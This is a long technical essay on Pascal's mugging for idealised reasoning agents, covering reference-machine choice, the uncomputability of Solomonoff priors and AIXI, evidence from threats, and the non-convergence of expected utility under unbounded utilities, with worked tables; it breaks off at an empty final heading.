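Leike and Hutter found that the choice of machine can matter more than this for an agent that acts. Given any computable policy, they construct a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow it. Half of the prior goes to an environment that behaves like the ordinary one as long as the agent obeys the policy, and gives zero reward forever once it disobeys. While the agent obeys, everything it sees is equally likely in both environments, so it never gets evidence against the threat. It disobeys only if it expects less from obeying than some small reward that the designer sets in advance.

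The policy could be "pay everyone who threatens you" or "never pay". The rewards in this construction lie between 0 and 1, so a bad choice of machine can determine what an agent does even without astronomical stakes. The translators between the two machines can also be short. If the designer sets the threshold at one thousandth, a 10-bit translator is enough to run ordinary programs on the dogmatic machine. The translator in the other direction has to include the policy, but a policy such as "never pay" is short.

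*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes a similar point about a measure of intelligence that scores an agent by its average reward under the universal prior. It says one can make the score depend almost entirely on the agent's performance in any single environment by picking the right machine. It mentions possibly choosing the machine with the fewest internal states. Leike and Hutter discuss other ways to find a natural machine. One attempt, by Markus Müller, rated machines by how easily they simulate each other, but the ratings never settle into a stable distribution. One could also require short translators to and from a trusted machine, but then someone has to choose the trusted machine.

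Experience may not resolve the disagreement before the agent has to decide. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* explains that the predictions of any two universal priors almost surely converge as data accumulate. But they converge in the limit, and the agent has to answer the stranger now. The theorem gives no date by which two priors will agree to within c/N, which is 10^-100 in the example. The data may also never include what the agent needs. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the results of acts it takes, but generally not of acts it doesn't take. An agent that refuses never finds out what would have happened if it had paid. If the victims live outside the simulation, it might not find out what happened when it refused, either.

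### Why no agent can finish the sum

Even if everyone agrees on a reference machine, the agent still has to find all the programs that produce each hypothesis, and no algorithm can do this in general. Some programs run for a very long time before they produce any output, and others run forever without producing any. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop.

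The agent can approximate the prior from below. It runs all programs in turn, giving each a little more time on every round, and whenever one of them produces h, it adds 2^(−L) to a running total. The total never goes down, and it approaches the true value without exceeding it. But the agent can't tell how close the total is, because a short program that has run for a trillion steps without producing h may still produce it on the next one.

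A matching approximation from above would solve the problem, but the agent can't get one by starting from 1 and subtracting the probability found so far for rival hypotheses. Some of the probability belongs to programs that run forever without producing output. That share never goes to any hypothesis, and the agent has no general way to work out how large it is.

To calculate the difference between two hypotheses, the agent keeps a running total for each. Either total may be larger at different points in the search. The table shows a hypothetical search in which the evidence favours neither hypothesis. Totals are in units of 2^-140, so a 134-bit program adds 64 units.

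| What the search finds | Total for p+ | Total for p− | Residual so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 134-bit program for p+ | 64 | 0 | 4.6 × 10^59 | pay |
| A 134-bit and a 137-bit program for p− | 64 | 72 | −5.7 × 10^58 | refuse |
| A 136-bit program for p+ | 80 | 72 | 5.7 × 10^58 | pay |
| A very slow 133-bit program for p− | 80 | 200 | −8.6 × 10^59 | refuse |

At every stage, the agent's answer outweighs the five dollars by a factor of at least 10^58, but the agent has no assurance that the next stage will give the same answer.

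Posterior probabilities are even harder to compute. The agent gets each one by dividing one running total by another, and because both totals keep rising, the result can rise or fall. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) proves that the conditional form of the prior, which gives the probability of what comes next given what came before, can't be approximated from below. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that it is "limit computable", meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right value, but never signals that they have settled. This extra difficulty doesn't affect the sign of p+ − p−, because both posteriors have the same denominator, but it does matter if the agent wants to know whether the difference is larger than c/N.

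No general procedure can find the sign of the difference between two acts' expected values, even without calculating the totals. AIXI needs only this sign to choose between the acts, and if the values tie, it can choose either. A procedure that always found the sign would therefore make AIXI computable, but Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is not computable on any universal reference machine.

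The proof supposes that some program computes AIXI's choices and builds an environment around it. The environment runs a copy of the program to predict the agent's actions. It gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent acts as predicted, and a reward of 1 at every later step once the agent does anything else. Since the environment is computable, it has some positive weight in the prior. After enough steps with zero reward, AIXI's expected reward from continuing is close to zero, and the weight of this environment alone is enough to make deviating better. So AIXI would deviate from the program's prediction, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its choices. The rewards here again lie between 0 and 1, so the difficulty does not come from the size of the stakes.

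Confirming that a difference is exactly zero is hard even when both numbers are computable. If the numbers differ, an agent that keeps calculating digits will eventually find out, but if they are equal, no number of digits will prove it. Leike and Hutter make the same observation about ties between acts, and suggest that an agent avoid the test by accepting any act whose value is within a small margin of the best. That seems sensible for rewards between 0 and 1, although they also show that on one specially constructed machine, even an agent that always came within one ninth of the best possible value would have to solve uncomputable problems. In the mugging, a five-dollar margin is only 5 × 10^-100 of the 10^100 at stake, so the allowance makes very little difference.

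### What a computable agent has calculated

Yudkowsky's argument was about an agent that could not finish the sum. His post describes an AI that runs "some bounded analogue" of Solomonoff's method, and he told Andrew that "the priors have to come from some computable procedure". One commenter doubted that such an AI would be dangerous, because it would have to go through so many hypotheses that it would be "a brick, with a progress bar" that did not visibly move until the last proton had decayed. But a designer can limit the search. Hutter proposed a version of his agent that considers only programs up to a fixed length and gives each a fixed time per step. This makes the computation finite, though it is still enormous because each additional bit of length doubles the number of programs.

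An agent like this uses a computable prior in place of the universal one. Within that prior, p+ − p− is a definite number, and if it isn't zero, the agent can find its sign. The agent can then truthfully report that one hypothesis is more probable than the other, relative to a particular reference machine and method of approximation. This is enough to raise Yudkowsky's worry, because an agent that maximises expected value will act on the number it has. But it doesn't support the claim that the agent has discovered which hypothesis an ideal reasoner would favour.

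More computing power lets the agent examine more programs, but its prior will still rule out some computable sequences. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* uses an argument by Hilary Putnam to show that every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Each digit of that sequence is whichever of 0 and 1 the prior makes less likely given the earlier digits, or 0 if they are equally likely. The sequence is computable because the prior is. The prior gives each digit a probability of at most 1/2, so it gives the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero.

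Different approximations can rule out different sequences, so experience may not bring the agents who use them into agreement. Two agents might share a reference machine, differ only in how they cut off the search, and disagree forever about the sign of p+ − p−. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* also cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart about agents whose priors rule out different sequences. At least one of the two must give positive probability to their moving towards the greatest possible disagreement as they learn from the same evidence.

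A computable agent can't calculate p+ or p− under the universal prior, but it can sometimes prove that they are equal. To do so, it must prove that a symmetry pairs off all the programs for the two hypotheses and leaves its evidence unchanged. The agent can establish exact cancellation only by proof, not by adding up programs and watching the difference shrink.

Without such a proof, the agent might use evidence to make the sign the same on every machine. If the two hypotheses tie on one machine, the evidence must favour one of them by more than the factor of 2^(k+j) that the invariance theorem allows. Otherwise, another machine might still give the opposite sign. A stranger's word is unlikely to be evidence that strong unless the translators are very short.

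## Weighing the evidence that favours one side

Suppose an agent has fixed its reference machine and proved that the two hypotheses have equal priors, 10^-40 each. The ratio of the posteriors then depends only on what the stranger said:

p+/p− = (probability of his words if refusing brings the harm) / (probability of his words if paying brings the harm)

Statisticians call this fraction the likelihood ratio, and it is exactly 1 if his words favour neither hypothesis.

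### Whether the threat can be no evidence at all

McCabe typed QWERTYUIOP without fear because he saw no "entanglement", or statistical connection, between the keys and anyone's death. In the comments on *Pascal's Mugging*, one commenter answered that the stranger's case is different, because the stranger said what he would do and people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Another found it very implausible that the threat was "literally zero Bayesian evidence", but thought it might be weak enough to weaken the problem considerably. Yudkowsky replied, "Nothing could possibly be that weak." In his view, any connection between words and facts would settle the choice unless it was about as tiny as the stakes were large.

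Michael Vassar disagreed, expecting equal posteriors because of a "lack of entanglement between claims and facts". A commenter who agreed with him contrasted the threat with a report that someone is being attacked around the corner. We ought to go and look, even without proof, because we know that such reports are often true, but we have no such experience of visitors from outside a simulation.

The French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson described a witness of this kind in 1837. In *English Translation of Poisson's "Recherches sur la probabilité des jugements"* (2019), the witness reports which of m kinds of number was drawn from an urn. If he has no idea which was drawn, his probability of naming the right number is 1/m, the same as for a blind guess. With two possibilities, that probability is 1/2, so his report gives no evidence for either one.

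Poisson's witness suggests a simple model of the stranger. Suppose that one of the two hypotheses is true and that he names one act, paying or refusing, as the one that brings the harm. With probability t he knows which act it is and names it. With probability f he knows and names the other. Otherwise he picks one at random. The likelihood ratio of his threat is then

(1 + t − f) / (1 − t + f)

This equals 1 only if t and f are exactly equal. Vassar's view therefore requires either that the stranger never knows which act brings the harm, or that his truthful and false warnings balance perfectly. We have no experience with such beings, so we have no grounds for assigning t − f any particular value, including zero.

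### What one part in 10^50 is worth

Suppose the threat favours the first hypothesis by only one part in 10^50. With the standard stakes of 10^100 and a cost of 1:

p− = 10^-40

p+ = 10^-40 × (1 + 10^-50)

p+ − p− = 10^-90

Residual = 10^100 × 10^-90 = 10^10

D = 10^10 − 1

The agent should pay, because the residual is worth fifty billion dollars at five dollars a unit. In the model of the stranger, t needs to exceed f by only 5 × 10^-51 to produce that residual.

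### Why a powerful being would hardly need five dollars

Hiller and Hasan accept that the threat is evidence, but argue that it counts against the stranger's powers. In a footnote, they apply Bayes' rule to the hypothesis that the mugger has superpowers, given that he is trying to mug Pascal. A being who could hand out quadrillions of happy days would have little need to steal a wallet, so a mugging is much less likely from someone with the powers than from an ordinary crook. Seeing one therefore makes the powers less probable. They conclude that, contrary to what Yudkowsky and Bostrom suggest, hearing the mugger's claim should not make Pascal more confident that it is true. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post had reasoned the same way, expecting anyone with "reality breaking powers" to find a better use for them.

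The mugger in Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* does offer a motive. He says that Pascal's currency is worth a lot in the Seventh Dimension and that an influx of it would help the orphans there. If he has the powers he claims, this motive makes it more likely that he would mug someone. But a crook could easily invent the same story, and the extra detail lowers the story's prior probability.

Suppose Hiller and Hasan are right, and a being with the powers is a million times less likely to attempt a mugging than a crook is. If both hypotheses attribute the powers to the stranger, both probabilities fall by a factor of a million:

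| | Before the argument | After it |
|---|---|---|
| p− | 10^-40 | 10^-46 |
| p+ − p− | 10^-90 | 10^-96 |
| Residual | 10^10 | 10^4 |
| D | about 10^10 | 9,999 |

The agent should still pay. The argument makes it less probable that the stranger has the powers, but it doesn't bear on whether a being who had them would harm people who refuse or people who pay. The residual would fall to the cost of paying only if a being with the powers were ten billion times less likely to attempt the mugging than someone without them. Even then, the stranger could raise the residual again by naming larger stakes, unless the probabilities fell in proportion.

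Bostrom's dialogue separates whether the mugger has magical powers from whether he would keep his promise. Pascal gives the powers a probability of one in a quadrillion (10^-15), and the powers together with a kept promise one in 10 quadrillion, so he assumes a 10 per cent chance that a mugger with the powers would reward him for paying. If he gave the same chance to an equal reward for refusing, the two would cancel. If he gave the reward for refusing a 9 per cent chance instead, the difference in probability would be 10^-17, the expected value left over from the mugger's final offer would be 10 units, and Pascal should hand over the wallet.

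Strong evidence for the powers has the same limitation. In Yudkowsky's later post *Pascal's Muggle*, a shabbily dressed person asks for five dollars to save a googolplex of lives, then snaps their fingers and makes a giant silhouette appear. Such a display should raise both p+ and p− enormously, but by itself it doesn't show which choice will lead the person to use their powers.

However, the footnote need not lower both probabilities equally. On some hypotheses, the stranger is an ordinary crook and the operator of the simulation punishes people who give in to crooks. A mugging is as likely on these hypotheses as in a world with no powers, so the footnote doesn't lower their probability. Suppose these hypotheses made up nearly all of p−, while nearly all of p+ came from hypotheses on which the stranger has the powers. After the millionfold reduction, p+ would be about 10^-46 and p− still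 10^-40, giving a residual of about −10^60. The agent would then refuse at almost any price. For the five dollars to determine its choice, the agent would need to show that operators who punish refusal balance those who punish payment, which brings back the problem of pairing hypotheses.

### Honesty, tests and lies

The best reason to think that t exceeds f is that people who make threats tend to carry them out against those who refuse, not those who comply. One commenter noted that nobody has an obvious reason to torture the victims only if he gets the money. Others doubted that this applies to the stranger. If his claim is true, he is not a person in the usual sense, so generalisations about people may not hold for him. If it is false, he opened the conversation with an outrageous lie to make money. Someone replied that the connection would be weaker for a being of another kind, but expected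 it to be "above zero".

A witness of ordinary honesty can make a very improbable report credible. *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (2016) discusses the philosopher John Earman's reply to David Hume's argument against miracles, and uses the example of a witness who testifies that John Doe has won the lottery. Suppose a million people each hold one ticket and the witness names the right winner 99 per cent of the time. The report raises the probability that Doe won from one in a million to 99 per cent, provided the witness's mistakes are spread evenly over the other ticket holders. The stranger's false statements would not be spread evenly, because a liar who wants money picks the threat he thinks will get it.

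The size of the threat may also be a reason for doubt. Baumann (2009) points out in *Counting on numbers*, a reply to Bostrom, that the mugger did not object when Pascal found larger promises less credible. A commenter, Clough, applied the same idea to threats. He would worry if someone threatened to kill one person unless he paid $5,000, be about a tenth as worried if the number were 1,000, and ignore a threat to kill a million. He inferred that beyond some point, credibility falls faster than the threatened harm grows. This would make the five dollars decisive in the standard example only if t − f fell below about 5 × 10^-61.

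Yudkowsky answered that the first nuclear physicists had to calculate whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, rather than assume it was improbable just because so many people would die. The comparison seems imperfect because the number of possible victims doesn't affect whether air burns, whereas a crook chooses a number for its effect on the listener, so a huge number is some evidence that he made it up. Robin Hanson suggested a related limit on how strongly any one person's claims could correlate with the fate of so many people. Clough's examples don't show how fast the probability would keep falling from a million deaths to 3^^^^3.

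People's general honesty clearly affects the ordinary consequences, such as whether an angry mugger will hit someone who refuses. It changes the chance of the enormous harm only if beings with the powers the mugger claims are also generally honest, and nobody has observed any such beings.

The possibility that the stranger is testing the agent could favour either paying or refusing. One commenter thought the most likely explanation for meeting a Pascalian mugger was that someone was testing our simulation for "coherence in expected utility calculations" and would shut it down if we failed. But the commenter did not say which answer would fail. An examiner might punish refusal for departing from expected value, or punish payment as a sign of gullibility. Both possibilities concern the enormous harm, and the ordinary behaviour of muggers is a poor guide to either.

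The effect of a lie depends on what it is about. If the stranger is lying about having powers, only the ordinary consequences remain. If he has powers but exaggerates them to get a higher price, as one commenter suggested he might, N is smaller than he claims but the sign stays the same. If he has named the wrong act, paying leads to the enormous harm, and the lie counts towards p−. The agent must also ask what the stranger knows, because a liar who is mistaken can name the right act. Poisson gave the example of a witness who is certainly mistaken and also wants to deceive. If there are only two possibilities, the witness tells the truth, because he believes the wrong one and announces the other.

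### Past dealings

Suppose the stranger has made twenty small threats before and carried out each one when his victim refused. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating how likely a pattern is to continue, the probability that he carries out the next one is 21/22, or about 95 per cent. This is a good reason to take another small threat seriously.

The mugger's record of breaking windows when he threatened to is a weaker reason to believe that he will cause 3^^^^3 deaths. One commenter wrote that if a familiar mugger suddenly claimed such powers, he would think it enormously more likely that the man had developed a brain disease that made him lie. Someone replied that "enormously higher probability is not 1". The possibility of illness lowers the chance that the powers are real, but as with Hiller and Hasan's argument, a difference between p+ and p− can remain. Past dealings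 make that difference favour paying only if the man would still keep his threats with his new powers, and twenty broken windows provide almost no information about whether he would.

### What a known policy of paying would cause

An agent known to pay will attract more muggers. Several commenters on *Pascal's Mugging* saw this as the real reason to refuse, and one warned that "anyone can yank my chain" by making unfounded claims with large enough numbers. If a reputation for paying brought a million extra demands for five dollars, meeting them would cost a million units, which is only a ten-thousandth of the residual of 10^10 in the example. An agent that maximises expected value might welcome the extra demands if each offered a similar bargain.

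The policy matters much more if it changes the chance of the enormous harm. The commenter who doubted that the threat was zero evidence also noted that paying every mugger could "interfere with responding to any real threat", for instance by leaving the agent with no money when one came. A being with real powers might also threaten only those who are known to pay. Any harm that would happen because the agent had paid belongs in p−, even if it comes years later. In the example, p+ exceeds p− by 10^-90. If that figure leaves out these effects, and including them would add 3 × 10^-90 to p−, the residual would become −2 × 10^10 and the agent should refuse.

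But a policy of refusing might also provoke such a being to carry out a threat as a warning to others, which would add to p+. Nobody has evidence about the size of either effect. Another commenter proposed judging the rule of paying instead of the single payment, and accepted that if refusing still turned out to do more harm, being open to such threats might be correct, "however counterintuitive and absurd". Most of these effects disappear if a payment stays secret, though the stranger may still come back and ask for more.

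### What an evaluator should record

A post called *Does this solve Pascal’s Muggings?* gives an example in which the evidence favours neither side. A politician claims that an imaginary place called Utopi-doogle will survive only if every able-bodied adult stamps the same foot at once while saying "Abracadabra". In the example, stamping the left foot is as likely to destroy the place as to save it, so the post concludes that people should ignore the proposal. In a real case, an evaluator would have to establish that the chances were equal, so the record needs the direction and strength of each piece of evidence, and the grounds for the figure.

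| Evidence | What it can change | Direction for the enormous harm | Support for its strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tend to act on their threats | Ordinary consequences, and the enormous harm if the tendency carries over | Towards paying | Observations of ordinary people only |
| A powerful being would not need the money | The sizes of p+ and p− | None if both fall equally | A rough comparison of motives |
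| The stranger may be testing the agent | The enormous harm | Unknown | None |
| He may be lying about his powers | Ordinary consequences | None | Long experience of fraud |
| He kept smaller threats before | Ordinary consequences, and the enormous harm if the habit carries over | Towards paying | A few small cases |
| Others will learn that the agent pays | Ordinary consequences and the enormous harm | Unknown | Some for ordinary demands, none for the enormous harm |

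Pieces of evidence combine by multiplication if they are independent under each hypothesis. If honesty favours p+ by one part in 10^50 and the chance of a test favours p− by one part in 10^49, the residual changes from 10^10 to about −9 × 10^10. An evaluator who left out the test would recommend the wrong act, even if they estimated the effect of honesty perfectly.

Observation alone could not supply figures this precise. A likelihood ratio of 1 + 10^-50 means that in the model, the stranger names the right act in a fraction 1/2 + 2.5 × 10^-51 of cases. An evaluator would need about 4 × 10^100 independent cases just to make the typical sampling error as small as this departure from chance. A strong tendency would show up in far fewer cases, but they would still have to involve beings with the powers in question. The strength column should therefore be left blank for most rows of the table,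 since the agent would multiply any number written there by 10^100.

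## Checking whether the expected value exists

The formula D = −c + N(p+ − p−) contains one pair of enormous stakes, but an agent with the universal prior has to consider infinitely many. It gives some probability to every computable hypothesis, so an act's expected value has to include them all. Besides the stranger's threat, there are hypotheses on which paying or refusing leads to a loss of 10^200 units, 3^^^^3 units, or more. The agent can't leave these out, because they might outweigh the threat. There is always another hypothesis with higher stakes, so the sum has no last term.

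An endless sum has a value only if its running total settles on a number, as the total of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … settles on 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes a game for which the total never settles. A fair coin is flipped until it lands heads, and the player receives 2^n units, where n is the number of flips. Ending on the first flip contributes 1/2 × 2 = 1 to the expected value, ending on the second contributes 1/4 × 4 = 1, and so on, so the expected value is infinite even though every prize is finite. Hájek and Smithson pointed out that any act with a chance of leading to this game, however small, also has infinite expected value. If paying the stranger and refusing both carry such a chance, D is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

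### Why the terms do not shrink

*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) shows that an agent with the universal prior and an unbounded, computable utility function faces this problem for every act it hasn't yet tried, even without a coin-flipping game. De Blanc models the environment as a function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The input stands for the agent's act and the output for the result, to which the agent assigns a utility. The agent has already tried a finite number of inputs and seen their outputs.

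The theorem assumes that the agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits these observations. Each function must have a probability above some positive bound that can be computed from the function's program. The universal prior is itself uncomputable, but it meets this condition because it gives an environment with an L-bit program a probability of at least 2^(−L), which can be computed by counting the bits. The utility function must also be unbounded, and its absolute value must never fall below some computable, unbounded function. Under these assumptions, the expected utility of any untried input k does not converge.

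1. Number all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on. Let B(x) be the largest output that any of the programs from 0 to x gives for input k, ignoring those that never finish.

2. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. Suppose it exceeded some computable function f only finitely often. Adding a large enough constant to f would then give a computable function F that was always greater than B. But one can write a program that finds its own number, p, and outputs F(p). This program is one of those from 0 to p, so B(p) is at least F(p), which is a contradiction.

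3. Any program that finishes on input k with some output v can be turned into an environment. The environment repeats the recorded results for the inputs the agent has tried. For any other input, it searches for the first result whose utility is at least v in size, and returns that. The search always succeeds because utility is unbounded. If v is the record B(j), the environment has a utility of at least B(j) and still fits all the evidence.

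4. The probability of each such environment has a computable lower bound, so a program can calculate how much utility would bring probability times utility up to 1. Let q(x) be the largest amount needed for any of the programs from 0 to x. Since q is computable, B exceeds it infinitely often. Each time it does, the sum gains a term of size at least 1.

A sum can converge only if its terms shrink towards zero, and infinitely many of these terms never fall below 1.

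Yudkowsky had observed that the stakes in a hypothesis can grow much faster than its probability shrinks, using 3^^^^3 as his example. De Blanc's proof shows that this happens again and again under any computable penalty for complexity. A designer might replace 2^(−L) with 2^(−2^L), giving a 20-bit program a probability with more than 300,000 zeros after the decimal point, but B would still grow faster than the probability shrank. Dividing each hypothesis's probability by its stakes would make the sum converge, but such a prior has no computable lower bound of the kind the theorem requires.

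### Policies, and four ways out

An agent that acts repeatedly needs to compare policies, which are rules for choosing each act based on everything that has happened so far. De Blanc's second paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), extends his result to policies. The agent's utility here depends on its infinite sequence of perceptions. The theorem applies if some program can compute, from the beginning of a sequence, a minimum utility that holds however the sequence continues, and if these minimums have no upper limit.

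The environments in the proof play back a sequence with a utility of at least B(j), whatever the agent does. If utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If utility has no lower limit, as when the possible harms are unlimited, expected utility is minus infinity or undefined. If utility has neither limit, expected utility is undefined. Learning from experience doesn't solve the problem, because each of these environments assigned probability 1 to the agent's past perceptions, so by Bayes' rule its posterior is at least as high as its prior.

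De Blanc lists four assumptions one could give up. One is that the agent cares only about its perceptions. He calls this perhaps his most questionable assumption, since it resembles caring about one's perception of one's family and not about the family. It also matters for the mugging, because the 3^^^^3 victims might live where the agent will never see them. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that cares about such victims, but de Blanc thinks the argument may generalise. Its main step seems to need only a program that can search for worlds of ever greater utility.

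The agent could also have an uncomputable utility function. De Blanc's example is an agent that values a sequence of perceptions by the length of the shortest program that produces it. This utility is unbounded, but he states that every policy's expected utility is finite. Short programs can't produce the sequences this agent values most, so the utility can't grow faster than the probability falls. But few people value complexity for its own sake, and an agent that counts lives can't use this solution.

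A third possibility is to consider fewer hypotheses. If the agent considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time, it adds a finite number of terms, so the sum exists. But the largest stakes that happen to fall within those limits may then determine the answer. De Blanc calls a bounded utility function perhaps the simplest approach, since it guarantees convergence under any prior.

### Whether the difference can converge

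To choose between two acts, an agent needs only the difference between their expected values, which can exist even when neither expected value does. Mark Colyvan's Petrograd game pays one unit more than the St. Petersburg game however many times the coin is flipped. Both games have infinite expected value, but subtracting outcome by outcome gives a difference of exactly 1. Colyvan proposed choosing between acts by multiplying their difference in utility in each state of the world by that state's probability and adding the results.

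The environments in de Blanc's proofs don't rule this out. In each, the huge payout arrives for any untried input or under any policy, so it cancels in the subtraction, just as a harm would if it happened whether or not the agent paid the stranger.

A small change to the construction fixes this. Let k stand for paying and k′ for refusing, neither of which the agent has tried. Build the environments as before, but have them run the search only for k and return the same fixed result for k′. If the absolute value of that result's utility is at most some whole number s, the difference in utility between the two acts is at least B(j) − s. The function q + s is computable, so B exceeds it infinitely often, and each time the difference multiplied by its probability is at least 1. The expected difference therefore doesn't converge either.

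The same construction works with k and k′ exchanged. If there is no limit to the possible harms, there are infinitely many environments in which paying brings a harm that contributes at least 1 unit against paying, and infinitely many in which refusing does the same against refusing. These are Pascalian hypotheses and their opposites. Their contributions to D add up without limit in both directions, so D has no value, not even an infinite one, and an agent can't "just compute it", as Yudkowsky expected.

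Comparing gambles by their differences also causes a problem when the differences do converge. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane show in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables* that, for gambles like the St. Petersburg game, it can require an agent to prefer one of two gambles that offer the same prizes with the same probabilities. Let Y be the winnings from a St. Petersburg game. A second gamble flips another fair coin and pays 2 units on heads and 2Y on tails. It pays 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4 and so on, just as the original does. But whatever Y turns out to be, the second gamble pays 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 2Y = Y + 1 on average, so the expected difference is 1 and the agent must prefer the second gamble.

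### Pairing opposites means choosing how to add

Someone who believes in exact cancellation might accept all this and still pair each hypothesis with its opposite before adding. Each pair then contributes zero, the pairs add up to zero, and D is −c. The simplest series that doesn't settle shows what this step assumes:

1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …

The running totals of the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … alternate between 1 and 0. Grouping the terms as (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + … gives 0, but grouping them as 1 + (−1 + 1) + (−1 + 1) + … gives 1. Taking two positive terms for each negative one makes the total grow without limit. The terms are the same each time, so a total of zero depends on how they are paired.

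Symmetry alone doesn't justify that decision. If exchanging "pay" and "refuse" leaves the agent's information unchanged, the residual must equal its own negative, so it is zero if it exists, but the symmetry doesn't show that it exists. Alexander and Hutter's symmetrical machine avoided this difficulty because its rewards were limited.

If the hypotheses in each pair cancel only approximately, the sum doesn't converge. Suppose each opposite hypothesis is half as probable as the original, as on a machine where reversing the condition adds one bit to the program. Each pair leaves half of the original's contribution. Half of a computable bound is still computable, so de Blanc's argument applies again, and infinitely many pairs leave a residual of at least 1.

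### The Pasadena game

Order can matter even when the terms do shrink to zero. In the Pasadena game, which Nover and Hájek introduced in *Vexing expectations* (2004), someone again flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If this takes an odd number of flips, n, the player wins 2^n/n units. If n is even, the player loses 2^n/n units. Multiplying each payoff by its probability, 1/2^n, gives

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

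In this order, the sum converges to ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, which is about 0.69. Taking two positive terms for each negative one gives a different total. To see this, write half of the series underneath the original, with zeros as spacers, and add the columns:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | … | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original series | 1 | −1/2 | 1/3 | −1/4 | 1/5 | −1/6 | 1/7 | −1/8 | … | ln 2 |
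| Half of it, spaced out | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/4 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | −1/8 | … | 0.5 ln 2 |
| Sum of the two | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | −1/2 | 1/5 | 0 | 1/7 | −1/4 | … | 1.5 ln 2 |

The bottom row contains every term of the original series exactly once, but two positive terms now come before each negative one, and the total is about 1.04. If the game cost 0.8 units to play, an agent using the original order would decline and an agent using the new one would accept.

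Bernhard Riemann's rearrangement theorem shows that the terms can be reordered to give any total, because the positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative terms alone add up to minus infinity. To reach 100, one adds positive terms until the total passes 100, then negative terms until it falls below, and repeats. The total misses 100 by less each time because the terms shrink. Nover and Hájek imagine writing the payoffs on cards and dropping them. Picking the cards up in a different order can change the calculated value even though the game is the same.

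De Blanc's series is worse behaved because infinitely many of its terms have an absolute value of at least 1, so no reordering can make it converge. Only grouping the terms, which leaves out the running totals within each group, can produce a finite answer.

| Series | Do the terms shrink to zero? | Effect of reordering | Effect of grouping neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … | No | Never converges | Can give 0 or 1 |
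| Pasadena game | Yes | Gives any total | None on a convergent order |
| De Blanc's difference between two acts | No | Never converges | Gives zero if each pair of opposites matches exactly |

One could choose an official order for adding the terms, such as the order of the coin flips or, for the universal prior, the order of program length. Nover and Hájek reject a privileged order for the Pasadena game, and program length depends on the reference machine. In a later paper, *Perplexing expectations*, they suggest that additional axioms about preferences might settle the game's value, which the existing axioms do not determine.

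Kenny Easwaran proposed using long-run averages. If a player fixes a large enough number of plays in advance, their average winnings will almost certainly be close to ln 2. But a player who can choose when to stop can almost certainly make as much profit as they like at any fixed price per play. *Expectations and choiceworthiness* (J. McKenzie Alexander, 2011) argues that the long-run average can be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth, which seems especially relevant to a threat the agent will face only once. *Flummoxing expectations* (Wilkinson, 2024) shows that other extensions of the theory often fail to compare options even when the right ranking seems obvious.

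### Favourable bets that add up to a sure loss

An agent might try to avoid the endless sum by evaluating one offer at a time. McGee (1999), in *An airtight Dutch book*, argued that this can ruin an agent with unbounded utility. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one as favourable, but that together guarantee a loss. In the version that Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) present in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and offers an endless series of bets on which toss that will be:

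| | Toss 1 (1/2) | Toss 2 (1/4) | Toss 3 (1/8) | Toss 4 (1/16) | … | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +3 | | | | | 1.5 |
| Bet 2 | −4 | +9 | | | | 0.25 |
| Bet 3 | | −10 | +21 | | | 0.125 |
| Bet 4 | | | −22 | +45 | | 0.0625 |
| … | | | | −46 | … | … |
| All bets | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | … | −1 |

Bet 1 also loses 1 unit if the coin never lands tails, which has a probability of zero. Every bet has positive expected value, and the values in the last column add up to 2. But an agent that takes every bet loses 1 unit no matter which toss is the first to land tails. The two results, 2 and −1, differ because they come from adding the same probability-weighted payoffs in different groups.

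McGee concluded that a rational agent's utility must be bounded. Arntzenius and colleagues reject this because they deny that an agent must take all the bets just because each one is favourable. They compare the bets to an apple that Satan has cut into infinitely many pieces. Eve may keep any finite number of pieces, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Whatever else she takes, one more piece is always better, yet taking every piece is worse than taking none. The agent should therefore choose among complete sets of bets, even though there may be no best set.

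Yudkowsky's *Trust in Bayes* defends unbounded utility in a similar way. Taking one more bet is always better than stopping at any finite number, so no number is best, just as there is no best number to name if someone offers to give you as many dollars as you name. Yudkowsky would take a vast but finite number of bets. In the comments, Neel Krishnaswami replied that an agent can't insist on ordinary decision theory while using a utility function for which the theory's sums fail.

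Arntzenius and colleagues seem right that McGee's argument doesn't prove unbounded utility irrational. When they split the bets among infinitely many people, so that nobody risks more than a dollar, each person still has a favourable bet and the bookmaker is still sure to gain. But their solution requires an agent to compare complete sets of bets, and some of these have no expected value. For example, taking only the odd-numbered bets gives 1.5 − 2.5 + 2.625 − 2.875 + …, which doesn't converge because its terms approach 3 in size. If the terms are first grouped by bet, the sum converges to 5/3. An agent that judges a mugger's offer by the expected value of that offer alone has already grouped terms in a similar way.

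### Utility functions that give a universal agent a value

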